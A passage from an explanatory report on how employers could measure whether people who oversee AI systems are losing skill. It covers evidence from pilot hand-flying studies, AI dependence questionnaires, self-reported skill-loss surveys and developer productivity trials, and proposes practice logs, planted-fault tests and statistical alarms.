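The captains had more than four times as many flying hours but did worse at landing by hand. Nearly all the pilots were chosen at random and scheduled to take part, so the results don't just reflect which pilots were confident enough to volunteer. But the captains were also 20 years older, had left flight school much longer ago and flew a larger aircraft, and any of these differences could have contributed to their worse landings.

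In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected pilots, including captains and first officers from long-haul and short-haul fleets, which made it easier to separate the effect of rank from that of recent practice. Fleet was the best predictor of performance, with long-haul pilots doing worse. Haslbeck and Hoermann concluded that recent practice predicted manual skill significantly better than total experience, experience on the aircraft type or time since flight school.

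Casner and colleagues found that pilots' hand-flying was largely intact although few practised it regularly. This can be consistent with the studies above, because Casner and colleagues counted speed errors only if they exceeded 10 knots, whereas Ebbatson measured small variations among pilots who had just passed a proficiency check. Pilots could fly less smoothly and still stay within Casner and colleagues' limits.

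None of these studies followed pilots as their amount of practice changed. Skilled pilots may fly by hand more often because they feel confident doing it, which would produce the same correlations even if practice did nothing. The comparison between fleets is less vulnerable to this, since long-haul pilots have few landings to fly however confident they are. An airline could establish how much practice matters by randomly assigning some pilots extra hand-flown approaches and testing everyone several months later.

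Casner and colleagues describe earlier research suggesting that cognitive skills need more frequent practice than hand-eye skills, however well people have learned them. Overseers of AI rely mostly on cognitive skills, so while the evidence from hand-flying supports recording unaided practice, it can't show how often an engineer needs to practise finding faults alone.

### What employers would need to log

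Of the three quantities, hours of practice without AI have the best evidence as an indicator, but organisations rarely record them.

In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to give pilots more opportunities to fly by hand. The US Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) found that the FAA could not determine how often pilots did so. FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but no industry-wide analysis had checked this. Of the nine airlines the auditors visited, only two analysed data on autopilot use. The FAA therefore did not know whether its advice had led pilots to fly by hand more often.

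Better records would also have needed a clear definition of "manual". The auditors describe a level of flying in which the pilot controls the aircraft's path by hand while an automatic throttle controls speed and a flight director shows the pilot what to do. In fully manual flight, the pilot has neither aid. An airline that counted both kinds of flying as manual practice could record plenty of it for pilots who never controlled speed themselves, and speed control was the skill most clearly related to recent practice in Ebbatson's study.

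The same ambiguity would arise with AI. An engineer may write code without an assistant but rely on an automated reviewer to find her mistakes. She has practised writing code, but she has had little reason to look for faults. A useful log would record what she did and what help she had:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Date and time spent | 14 May, 90 minutes |
| Task and difficulty | Found why some customers had received two refunds, an unfamiliar fault |
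| Skill practised | Diagnosing |
| Help available | Manuals and web search, but no AI assistant or automated review |
| Result and feedback | Identified the right cause, and a colleague confirmed it that day |

Software could record automatically whether the AI was switched on, though it would miss an engineer who consulted a chatbot on her phone.

Gan and Gan point out that work records describe opportunities to learn, not the ability people gain from them. Two engineers may each log four hours of debugging, but one may spend them on a dozen varied faults and the other on one broken configuration file. Rules that require a minimum amount of recent practice have the same limitation. To find out how many hours are enough, an employer would have to compare work logs with repeated unaided tests of the same people.

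## Self-reported use and dependence

Work logs don't record what people do with AI on their own phones and accounts. The alternative is a questionnaire that asks people how much they use AI and how much they depend on it. Researchers have designed most of these questionnaires for students, but an employer could easily ask its overseers similar questions and treat a high score as a sign of lost skill.

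### How researchers build a dependence scale

A scale starts as a list of statements that people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In *Development and validation of the AI dependence scale for Chinese undergraduates*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2026) drew up 26 statements, many adapted from questionnaires about phone addiction and about how useful people find a technology. Five experts rated the statements, and the researchers dropped four that overlapped with others.

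The next step is factor analysis, which finds groups of statements that a person tends to answer similarly. Suppose students who feel anxious without AI also tend to feel insecure without it, but are hardly more likely than other students to let AI gather information for them. The analysis would put anxiety and insecurity in one group, called a factor, and information gathering in another. Researchers name each factor after reading its statements, so the names are interpretations. Wu and colleagues named their four factors emotional dependence, functional dependence (relying on AI to get work done), cognitive dependence (leaving the thinking to it) and loss of control (failing to cut down). The same factors fitted the answers of a second group of students.

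Researchers also report internal consistency, the degree to which people's answers to the statements go together. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, on which 1 is perfect consistency. For a scale with k statements and an average correlation of r between them:

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Alpha rises with the number of statements, so a high alpha doesn't mean that a scale measures a single thing. The 22 statements that Wu and colleagues kept have an alpha of 0.87, which corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.23. Five statements with the same average correlation would have an alpha of 0.60. The four factors correlate with one another at only 0.21 to 0.26, so two students can get the same total for different reasons. For example, one may panic when the chatbot is down, while the other calmly leaves all her note-taking to it.

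Finally, researchers check whether scores correlate as expected with other measures, which are usually also questionnaires. A scale can pass all these steps even if no participant has to do any work without AI.

### What agreement can mean

People can agree with a statement about dependence for many reasons. The examples below come from the scale by Wu and colleagues and from one by Zhang, Leng and Xu, who abbreviate generative AI to "GAI":

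| Statement | Source | What agreement might reflect |
|---|---|---|
| "I use GAI more frequently" | Zhang and colleagues | Habit, or a job that now requires AI |
| "I feel uneasy or insecure without the help of AI" | Wu and colleagues | Distress |
| "I replicate content generated by GAI to save time" | Zhang and colleagues | Convenience |
| "I prefer to delegate information gathering and content organization to AI" | Wu and colleagues | Reasonable delegation |
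| "I can no longer manage complex academic tasks without the assistance of AI" | Wu and colleagues | Lack of ability |

Only the last of these is about what a person can do. Another statement in the same scale begins "I am capable of completing tasks without AI" but adds that the person can't resist using it. Agreeing with either statement raises the dependence score, so the score rises both for a student who reports losing an ability and for one who reports still having it.

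Many scales ask about distress because researchers adapted them from addiction questionnaires. *AI Dependence and Self-Reported Creativity Among Chinese College Students* used five statements derived from a smartphone addiction scale, including one about feeling anxious and upset without AI. The scale in *AI dependency and academic motivation in higher education* derives from an internet addiction test, and the larger of its two factors is called "Cognitive Integration and Habit". Addiction may be a good model for someone who can't stop using a chatbot, but distress without AI doesn't necessarily indicate lost skill. An engineer may be furious when her AI agent is down and still find the fault herself, while a colleague may stay calm because he doesn't know how badly he would do.

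### Three recent scales

The AI Dependence Scale is by Wu and colleagues. On the Metacognitive Laziness Scale, also from 2026, students report whether they leave the planning and checking of their own learning to AI. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (Lau, Low and colleagues, 2025) presents the Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale, whose items cover good habits rather than dependence.

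| | AI Dependence | Metacognitive Laziness | Critical Thinking in AI Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Two groups of 400 students at one Chinese university | 144 students at one Hong Kong university, mostly in health subjects | 1,365 people in six studies, mostly American adults |
| Statements | 22 | 6 | 13 |
| Factors | Emotional, functional and cognitive dependence, and loss of control | One | Checking AI content, wanting to understand AI, and reflecting on its responsible use |
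| Cronbach's alpha | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.88 and 0.92 in the two main studies |
| Checked against | Academic confidence and reported AI use | Reported engagement and boredom in a course | Other questionnaires, trick questions, and fact-checking and writing tasks |
| Direct test of skill | None | None | Fact-checking |

In the Chinese study, students with higher dependence scores had less confidence in their academic ability (a correlation of −0.46). They also reported using AI for a wider variety of purposes (0.48) and more often (0.37), but hardly for longer (0.12). Students can be more or less confident than their ability warrants, so the link with confidence doesn't support the idea that handing over one's thinking leads to "skill atrophy", as Wu and colleagues say it does. Elsewhere in the paper, they more carefully describe dependence as a psychological vulnerability separate from performance.

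It is also unclear what a high score means. Wu and colleagues class an average rating of 3.5 or more as high dependence. The students averaged 3.94, with a standard deviation of 0.39, so if scores were normally distributed, nearly nine in ten would count as highly dependent. Yet 85% of them reported using AI no more than four times a week, and 11% said they never or rarely used it. Perhaps a student can depend heavily on AI while using it only twice a week, for her hardest assignments. But agreeing with any of the 22 statements raises the score, so students who tend to agree with questionnaire statements regardless of content will also look dependent.

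The Metacognitive Laziness Scale has a higher alpha with far fewer statements, which implies an average correlation of about 0.76 between its statements. Statements that nearly repeat one another produce a high alpha, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. Students who scored higher on the scale also reported more boredom (a correlation of 0.50) and more pretending to work (0.46) in a recent course. Bored students may well leave their work to AI, but boredom is weak evidence of whether they could do the work themselves.

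Lau and colleagues also tested people, first with four trick questions whose obvious answers are wrong, such as how much dirt is in a hole of a given size. Scores on their scale did not reliably predict the number of correct answers. The researchers reply that many people have seen such questions before and that answering them correctly depends heavily on general intelligence. This defence is reasonable, although they had predicted a link.

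The other test was closer to an overseer's work. A chatbot presented 12 claims, half of them false, to 191 adults, who marked each claim as correct or incorrect or said they were unsure. To mimic real chatbot use, the researchers gave some claims a relevant link and others a broken link, an irrelevant link or no link.

Each extra point on the five-point scale was associated with accuracy 6.9 percentage points higher, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.25. That is slightly weaker than the 0.3 in the earlier example, where only about a third of the people an employer investigated were among the least skilled.

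Some of this relationship may not reflect skill. Lau and colleagues counted "unsure" as a wrong answer, which favours people willing to guess. Participants also filled in the scale after the task, so they may have based their answers about their usual habits on what they had just done. The link was strongest for claims without a relevant source, where people had to rely on what they knew or look elsewhere. Willingness to search is valuable in an overseer, but it differs from knowing enough to recognise an error.

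The scale would also be a noisy way to track one person over time. When 122 people took it twice, two weeks apart, their two scores correlated at 0.65. If nobody's habits changed in those two weeks, noise alone would shift the scores of about one person in twenty by more than 1.6 standard deviations in either direction.

In two of the studies, people also completed a questionnaire about AI dependency. Those who reported more dependence did not report less critical thinking about AI. The correlation was −0.01 in one study and 0.19 in the other.

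### Reported and logged use

Questions about use are simpler than questions about dependence, and researchers can check the answers against logs. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, did this in the trial mentioned earlier, where some students could use AI while they studied a new topic and wrote an essay. Allowing students to use AI raised the share with logged use by 65.9 percentage points and the share who reported using it by 60.9. If anything, the reported increase should have been larger, because the question covered any AI tool, while the logs covered only the ChatGPT account that the researchers provided.

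Students were less accurate about what they had used AI for:

| Purpose | In the logs | Reported by students |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining concepts | 56% | 46% |
| Drafting text | 29% | 17% |
| Editing text | 23% | 14% |

Students left about two-fifths of their use of AI for drafting and editing out of their reports, compared with less than a fifth of their use of it for explanations. Drafting matters most for skill because the AI does work that the students would otherwise have practised.

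The students had permission to use AI, so they had little reason to hide it. They answered about a week later, and some had probably forgotten a brief request for a paragraph. A language model sorted the logged requests by purpose, and it may have counted some as drafting when students didn't see them that way. The figures are group totals, so they don't show how many students misreported.

Embarrassment may matter more when people are unsure whether AI use is acceptable. Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) report in *Underreporting of AI Use* that surveys of AI use in the same setting can disagree by up to 40 percentage points. They asked 338 university students about their own use and their peers' use, and found a significant gap between the answers. Kale told The Hechinger Report that students don't want their peers to think they are dishonest or can't do the work.

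People may describe their peers more honestly than themselves, but they may also overestimate how much their peers use AI. Usage logs would be needed to distinguish these possibilities. Workers could also have reasons to overstate or understate their own use. An engineer whose employer rewards AI adoption has a reason to exaggerate her use, while a benefits official who is supposed to exercise her own judgement has a reason to understate it.

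Differences in the wording of answer options can also make self-reports hard to compare. Verì (2026), in *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use*, analysed 98 interviews at a software company, in which people rated how often they used AI from 0 to 5. On the standard forms, 5 meant "Most working days", and 36 of 65 people scored 4 or 5. One team had a form on which 5 meant "More times / Days", and 31 of its 33 members scored 4 or 5. That team may have used AI more, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell, because the scales differed. An employer that rewords its survey from one year to the next will have the same problem comparing the results.

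### From "I depend on it" to "I could not do it without it"

If an engineer says she depends on AI, her employer can conclude that she could not do the work without it only by assuming that her answer accurately describes how she works. The evidence on reported use gives some reason to doubt that assumption. Asking whether she "depends" on AI also leaves more room for error than asking whether she used a particular tool, because "depend" is vague.

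People delegate work they can do perfectly well. A senior lawyer who has an assistant draft routine letters hasn't forgotten how to write one. An engineer may likewise use an agent because it is faster, because her manager expects it or because she finds the work dull. To conclude from her use of the agent that she has lost the skill, her employer must also assume that she hands work over because she can't do it.

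The statement "I could not do my job without AI" can reflect a lack of time as well as a lack of skill. A benefits official who decides 60 claims a day with AI might decide only 20 without it, just as accurately. She would be right to say that she could not do her present job without AI. Her agency would need more staff during an outage, but it would have no reason to retrain her. The problem would be a lack of skill only if her decisions became worse even when she had enough time.

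And if she does lack the skill, she may never have had it. A dependence score from one occasion can't distinguish deskilling from never-skilling.

A dependence scale measures how much a person relies on a tool, which is different from how skilled the person is. Suppose two engineers complete such a scale and then take a test of finding faults without AI. Farah has fifteen years' experience and now delegates all her coding to an agent. She scores 4.6 out of 5 for dependence but finds 17 of the 20 faults. George is new to the work and rarely uses AI because he doesn't trust it. He scores 1.8 and finds 6 faults. An employer that used the scale to decide whom to retrain would choose Farah, although George needs it more.

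Suppose a year later Farah finds only 11 faults in a comparable test. Her dependence score is still 4.6, because she was already delegating everything when she first answered. The questionnaire would have failed to detect a serious loss of skill, even though she answered honestly both times.

The Chinese students provide a hint of the same separation. Wu and colleagues found that dependence was higher among students in later years of their degrees, who presumably knew more about their subjects than first-years. But nobody tested their knowledge, and they may have known less than they would have without AI.

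### What questionnaires are good for

Questionnaires still have advantages. They cost little, and a company can survey a thousand people in a week, whereas testing them all on planted faults could take months. They also cover tools the company doesn't log and people's reasons for their actions, which logs don't record. A log may show that an engineer accepted an agent's repair, but only she can report whether she understood it, had no time to check it, or assumed somebody else would.

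Attitudes might also change before behaviour does. An engineer may start to feel that tracing faults by hand is pointless some months before she stops doing it, and she may stop some months before her skill declines. If so, a rise in Farah's dependence score when she first began to delegate, years earlier, could have been a useful warning. This is plausible but untested. The studies of all three scales measured people once or over a couple of weeks, so none could show whether dependence rises before skill falls.

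Employers can get better answers by asking about specific recent events. "How many faults did you trace last week without AI?" is easier to answer accurately than "Do you depend on AI?", and it measures practice, which has a clearer connection to skill. Verì similarly asked interviewees to describe a recent task. Anonymous surveys with results reported only by department would give people less reason to flatter themselves. Lau and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.01) between their scale and a measure of people's tendency to present themselves favourably, but their participants were answering researchers, not a manager who could send them for retraining.

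To find out whether a dependence scale gives early warning of deskilling, researchers could survey the same overseers every three months for two years and test them without AI each time. The scale would be useful if people whose dependence scores rose in one quarter tended to do worse on the tests in later quarters, including people who started out highly skilled.

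## Self-reported skill loss

An employer can also ask people directly whether they have lost any skills because of AI. These surveys are now common, but reports about them often treat three different questions as one: whether people worry about losing skills, whether they believe they have already lost some, and how well they think they could do the work today without AI.

Answers to questions about worry, skill loss and current ability can easily diverge. A radiologist may worry because she has read about the Polish endoscopists, although she reads scans as well as ever. An engineer may be sure that he has forgotten how to write database queries and not mind. A newly hired benefits official may correctly rate her own ability as low without having lost any skill.

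### What four surveys asked

The market research firm Ipsos questioned American clinicians for Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026). IBM (2026) surveyed full-time employees in 28 countries, and Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed people who used AI at work at least once a week. Anthropic (2025) surveyed its own engineers and researchers. None of the four tested anyone's skill, and they covered different questions:

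| Survey | People | Worry about loss | Belief in loss | Present ability without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolters Kluwer | 203 doctors and 152 nurses | Yes | Not reported | Only confidence in judging AI answers |
| IBM | 8,800 employees | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
| Lee and colleagues | 319 knowledge workers | No | No | Yes, as confidence |
| Anthropic | 132 engineers and researchers | Only in interviews | Only in interviews | No |

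In March 2026, Ipsos asked the clinicians, "How concerned are you about deskilling?" Of the doctors, 77% said they were concerned, as did 70% of the nurses. With samples this small, the difference could be due to chance.

The survey question doesn't specify whose skills are at risk or whether anyone has lost them yet. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reported the result as nurses and physicians worrying about losing "their" skills. But 68% of the patients surveyed were also concerned, presumably about their doctors' skills, and some of the doctors may have been thinking of colleagues or trainees.

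In the same survey, 73% of clinicians were at least somewhat confident that they could tell whether an AI answer was clinically valid without consulting another source. Since 74% were concerned about deskilling, at least 47% must have been both concerned and confident. An employer who looked at only one of these figures would conclude either that clinicians were losing their skills, from the level of concern, or that there was little to fix, from the level of confidence.

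IBM found that 60% of employees worried about skill erosion. Three in four of those worried employees, or 45% of all employees, said that AI had already eroded at least some of their skills, most often critical thinking. The share of all employees who believe they have lost skill could be higher, because IBM's announcement gives no figure for those who were not worried. The announcement also describes the worry as being about "their skills" in one place and about skill erosion in general in another, and it does not quote the survey question.

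The news site People Matters opened its report on the IBM study by writing that a majority of employees "believe" AI may be weakening important skills, but IBM's figures show that a majority worry about this, which is a different claim. HR Dive (2026) described workers as concerned that their skills had weakened, citing a survey by the software firm GoTo in which 46% of Generation Z workers said that relying on AI had made them less intelligent. Their answer expresses a belief rather than a worry, and it is about intelligence rather than any particular skill.

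Lee and colleagues asked 319 participants to describe real tasks for which they had used AI, and collected 936 examples. For each task, participants rated how much effort six kinds of thinking took with AI compared with without it, from "much less effort" to "much more effort". They reported less effort for understanding and organising ideas in 79% of cases, and for evaluating quality, the activity closest to oversight, in 55%.

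People can make less effort without losing skill. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that participants sometimes confused making less effort overall with thinking less critically. *Skill Development, Maintenance, Erosion, and Revaluation* (Oviedo-Trespalacios, Laksanadjaja and Torkamaan, 2026) cites their study as linking reliance on AI with reduced independent reasoning, although Lee and colleagues recorded only what people reported about their thinking.

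Lee and colleagues come close to measuring present ability with one question, "How confident are you in your ability to do this task without GenAI?" Participants were more likely to report thinking critically if they were more confident in themselves, and less likely if they were more confident in the AI. But they answered only once, so their answers can't show whether their confidence had fallen, let alone their ability. Lee and colleagues also note that confidence may not match expertise.

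The evidence that engineers fear losing their skills, for which Anthropic's survey is often cited, comes from 53 follow-up interviews. The questionnaire, *Claude at Work Survey*, has 24 questions, mostly about how people use Claude, how productive it makes them and how much they could delegate to it. None of them covers whether people have lost a skill or could still do the work alone.

The interviews, published in December 2025, show that people can believe they are losing skills without worrying about it. One engineer said, "I am for sure atrophying in my skills as a software engineer," but was untroubled, believing the skills were no longer needed and could come back if necessary. Another worried mainly about being unable to supervise Claude safely. A third used to explore every setting of a new tool but now asked AI instead, and so lacked the expertise. This case is closer to never-skilling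 than to deskilling, since the engineer had never learned the new tools. Researchers who asked only about "skill loss" in a survey would probably count all three together.

Anthropic does not report how many interviewees believed they had lost skill. It interviewed the first 53 people who responded, and they may have had unusually strong opinions. They were also talking about Claude to the company that makes it.

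### How well people judge their own ability

Even a precisely worded question about skill loss is useful only if people can judge their own skill. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses comparing people's ratings of their own ability with their measured performance, in areas ranging from schoolwork to sport. The average correlation was 0.29, which is too weak to identify the least skilled overseers reliably.

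That figure describes differences between people. If the same relationship held as one person's skill changed, an engineer whose skill fell by one standard deviation would lower her self-rating by 0.29 standard deviations. On a five-point scale where ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8, this is less than a quarter of a point, so she would probably tick the same box as before.

Doctors are not obviously better than other people at assessing their own competence. *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence* (Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 studies containing 20 comparisons between doctors' self-assessments and external measures. Thirteen comparisons showed little, no, or an inverse relationship. Several studies found the least accurate self-assessments among the doctors who were least skilled and those who were most confident.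 This is a good reason not to treat the 73% of clinicians who trusted their own judgement of AI answers as evidence that clinicians can judge those answers.

The finding about the least skilled resembles a famous result in psychology. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) describes Kruger and Dunning's 1999 finding that students in the bottom quarter placed themselves, on average, at the 62nd percentile, about 50 points too high. This is strong evidence that people judge themselves poorly, but weaker evidence for the common conclusion that incompetence itself prevents people from recognising it. If nobody had any insight into their own ability and every student guessed the 62nd percentile, the bottom quarter, whose true average is the 12.5th percentile, would still overestimate by about 50 points, and the top quarter would underestimate by about 25.

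If an engineer always overestimated her ability by the same amount, a fall in her self-rating would still show an employer that her skill had fallen. But AI could change how much she overestimates her ability, by making her feel more capable as her skill declines.

### Misjudging what AI does

The best-known evidence that people misjudge AI's effect on them comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 developers working on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when developers could use AI (95% interval 2% to 39%).

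The trial measured speed, not skill, so it does not show that the developers had lost any ability. It is still relevant, because judging whether AI has sped up one's work is similar to judging whether it has weakened one's skills. A developer can observe how many hours she spent with AI, but not how many she would have spent without it. Likewise, she can observe what she can do now, but not what she could have done had she kept practising.

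METR's February 2026 update reported a new experiment, begun in August 2025, in which returning developers finished tasks an estimated 18% faster with AI and newly recruited ones 4% faster, although both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. Developers who believe that AI speeds them up may well be right by now, but the 2025 result still shows that experienced people can be confidently wrong about its effect on their speed, even for work they have just finished.

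The developers' refusals are also a poor sign of lost skill, since they may only have wanted to save time.

In another experiment, *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), people used a language model to answer 20 reasoning questions from the American law school admission test and judged how well they had done. According to the summary in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), participants scored about three points higher than people usually do without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about four points. The usual pattern, in which low scorers overestimate themselves most, was weak or absent.

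*Beyond the Steeper Curve* suggests why AI could have this effect. A novice can usually get some idea of her skill from the quality of her essay, but with AI she may produce one that looks like an expert's. This is plausible, but people also overestimate themselves on tests without AI, so AI may not have caused the whole four-point error. Participants were also judging their performance with AI, and a person could misjudge that but still know exactly how well she would do alone.

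The Turkish school experiment comes closer to measuring unaided skill. Students who had practised with the ordinary chat program did worse on the exam than those who had only books, and *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that they did not recognise this. They took the exam without AI, so its polished output can't have misled them about their answers. But they couldn't see how they would have done after practising from books, so they could have judged their answers accurately and still not known that the chat program had held them back.

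People also misjudge how much they will use AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants said they would prefer to use it on 33% of a set of tasks, but people who had the option used it on 47%. The gap was especially large for easy tasks, and the researchers found no evidence that AI saved time or effort. An engineer who believes she stays in practice by doing the simple work herself may be doing less of it than she thinks.

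### How a loss can stay hidden

In *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development without performers' awareness?*, Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) give a theoretical explanation of how experts could lose skill without realising it. People judge their ability partly by their results. While an AI system helps, those results stay good even as the skills people no longer practise weaken, so they see no reason to think their ability has changed.

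An engineer can get worse at finding faults without more of them reaching customers. Suppose an AI agent gets 100 of every 1,000 changes wrong and an automated checker catches 80 of these. An engineer who finds 70% of the remaining 20 lets 6 faults reach customers. Two years later, she finds only 40%, but a better checker now catches 90 of the 100. She misses 6 of the remaining 10, so 6 faults still reach customers. Neither she nor her manager could tell from the results that her catch rate had fallen by 30 points. Even if the checker had not improved, the number of faults reaching customers would have risen only from 6 to 12 in 1,000 changes, which a small team could easily put down to bad luck.

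To notice her own skill loss, an overseer would have to try the work without AI, find out whether she had succeeded, and know how well she used to do on equally difficult tasks. This is much easier for some parts of her work than for others. If she has to take over a failed refund service and cannot write the repair, she knows at once. If she misdiagnoses a fault, the repair doesn't work and she finds out when customers complain again. But approving a change whose fault she missed feels the same to her as approving a sound one. Similarly, an endoscopist who misses a polyp on a day without AI has no sign that it was there.

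Self-reports should therefore be least reliable for noticing errors, which overseers do every day, and more reliable for taking over from the AI, which they may do once a year.

A study of accountants partly fits the argument. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information systems researcher, told Scientific American about accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This shows that skill loss can become apparent when a tool is removed, but it does not establish that the accountants were unaware of the loss beforehand.

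People do sometimes see how well they perform without AI. The engineer who no longer explored new tools mentioned having to ask AI about things during conversations with teammates. The knowledge workers whom Oviedo-Trespalacios and colleagues interviewed expected skill loss to show in meetings, where they have to answer without AI. Both examples mostly involve declarative knowledge. People can often tell that they have forgotten a fact, but an engineer who has become worse at spotting race conditions is unaware of the ones she misses.

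AI can also reduce the feedback people get from colleagues. One of the Dutch interviewees, who used AI to improve drafts, now received only two comments on them and so learned much less. With fewer comments, people are also less likely to find out that their own writing has become worse.

The interviews with 38 Dutch people show how hard it is to test Macnamara and colleagues' argument by asking people. About 80% expected that AI could harm professional skills over time, but about 70% described situations in which their own skills had hardly changed, and few considered themselves overdependent. They may have lost skill without noticing, but they may equally have been right. About 40% credited infrequent use or careful checking for their lack of decline, some did not use AI at all, and people can expect to lose skill in future without having lost any so far. Finding out whether they had lost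 skill would require testing them.

### Questions people can answer

Self-reports can still be useful. Zell and Krizan found that self-ratings agreed better with performance when they concerned a specific ability rather than a broad one, and when the task was familiar, simple or objectively scored. "Are you good at reviewing code?" is a poor question by this standard, because an engineer can take it to be about speed, tact or finding faults, and can compare herself with her team or with the whole profession.

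People also know about attempts that logs don't record, such as twenty minutes spent tracing a fault alone before asking the agent. Some of the engineers in Anthropic's interviews do certain tasks without Claude to maintain their skills. They have a better basis for judging those skills than colleagues who never do this.

Comparing oneself with a past self avoids one problem, because a person doesn't need to know how good everyone else is. But it relies on memory. Anthropic warns that its employees may have misremembered their productivity of twelve months earlier, and memories of skill are probably no more accurate. An engineer who has read several articles about deskilling may remember her former self as sharper than she was. Asking for one concrete example makes this harder:

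| Instead of asking | Ask |
|---|---|
| Are you worried about deskilling? | Which task, if any, do you worry that you could no longer do without AI? |
| Has AI eroded your skills? | Is there a task you did alone a year ago and failed to do alone in the past month? |
| Could you do your job without AI? | When did you last trace a fault without AI, how long did it take, and did your repair work? |
| How good are you at finding errors? | How many of 20 faults like these would you find without AI? |

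Questions about skill loss should include "I haven't tried" as an answer. Without that option, an engineer who has used AI for every task since spring has to guess, and her guess can't be told apart from a colleague's answer based on a real attempt. If most of a department chooses "I haven't tried", the employer learns that they are not practising, though not how skilled they are.

Fear of blame is another reason to keep the answers anonymous, which Anthropic recommends for future research. In IBM's survey, 43% of employees reported being blamed when something goes wrong with AI.

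The last question in the table has the advantage that an employer can check the answers. Suppose 100 engineers predict that they would find 15 of 20 planted faults on average, and a randomly chosen 25 of them take the test and find an average of 11. The engineers overestimate their performance by about four faults. A year later, the employer asks all 100 again and tests another random 25, who find an average of 8. If the average prediction is still 15, the engineers have not noticed their decline, and the employer can't use their predictions to detect it. If the average prediction has fallen to 12, the engineers are as overoptimistic as before but have noticed the decline. The employer could then reasonably use their predictions to decide when to test again.

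## Early warnings that oversight is weakening

A leading indicator's lead time is the time between its warning and the point at which oversight becomes inadequate. The indicator gives enough warning only if its lead time is at least as long as the employer's response time, which is the time needed to retrain people or bring in help.

Suppose an employer needs each engineer to catch at least 65% of the faults in AI-written code. One engineer catches 80% in December, but from January her catch rate falls by 1.5 points a month, so it reaches 65% in October. If retraining takes three months, the employer must learn of the decline by July, when she still catches 69.5%. A warning in September would come too late for retraining, though a colleague could still double-check her reviews.

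Gan and Gan suggest estimating the response time from how long trainees take to become competent. This estimate is cautious because trainees start catching some errors before they are fully competent. The speed of decline is harder to estimate because researchers have not yet measured how reviewers' ability to find errors changes over years of working with AI.

### What changes first

Practice should fall first, then unaided test scores and catch rates, and incidents should rise last. This order is a prediction, and nobody knows how many months separate the steps.

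Incidents are the last warning sign to appear because most missed errors do no visible harm. Suppose the engineer reviews 400 changes a month, of which 40 are wrong. If her catch rate drops from 80% to 65%, she misses 14 faults a month instead of 8. If one missed fault in twenty causes an incident, her misses will cause about eight incidents a year instead of five, an increase her manager could easily attribute to bad luck. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, so employers should count incidents, but they can't wait for incidents to show that oversight is weakening.

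Results achieved with the AI's help can even improve while people's own skill disappears. Gan and Gan simulated three organisations whose automated checkers differ in quality. Each organisation pays for whatever amount of practice and training minimises its total costs, including the harm from missed errors:

| Quality of the checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught with the checker | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
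|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Highest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker catches nearly everything until the checker fails, and then misses almost four errors in five. Signs of this weakness would appear in its practice records but not in its everyday results. It largely recovers within ten periods because it starts retraining at once.

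These figures come from a model that uses invented inputs and assumes skill fades without practice, so they can't show that real reviewers decline this way. But they do show that even a careful organisation could let its reviewers' skill fade because practice no longer seems worthwhile.

### A monthly alarm

Once skill starts to fall, planted errors can reveal it. Suppose an employer plants 20 faults a month among the changes an engineer reviews. She normally catches 80% of them, or 16 on average, and an alarm sounds in any month when she catches 12 or fewer. If her true catch rate is p, the chance of an alarm is:

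P(12 or fewer caught) = Σ C(20, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to 12

Here C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k faults out of 20. If her catch rate is 80%, the monthly chance of an alarm is 3.2%. If the rate drops to 65%, the chance is 39.9%. The average wait is one divided by the monthly chance, so an alarm comes after about 2.5 months on average if her catch rate has dropped to 65%, and after about 31 months if it is still 80%.

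At one false alarm per reviewer every 31 months, an employer with 50 such reviewers would get about 1.6 a month, or 19 a year. If each led to three months of retraining, the employer would waste a lot of time on people who had just had a bad month. The alarm takes an average of 2.5 months to detect a real decline, but about 13% of reviewers whose catch rate had dropped to 65% would still not have set it off after four months.

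The calculation assumes that the planted faults are equally hard from month to month. If December's faults are harder, many reviewers will set off the alarm at once. The employer also has to track how many correct changes each reviewer rejects, because a reviewer who rejects everything will never set off the alarm.

### Adding up small shortfalls

The monthly rule does not take earlier months into account. An engineer who catches 13 faults three months in a row never triggers it, although three such months are much stronger evidence of decline than one. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart keeps a running total of these shortfalls.

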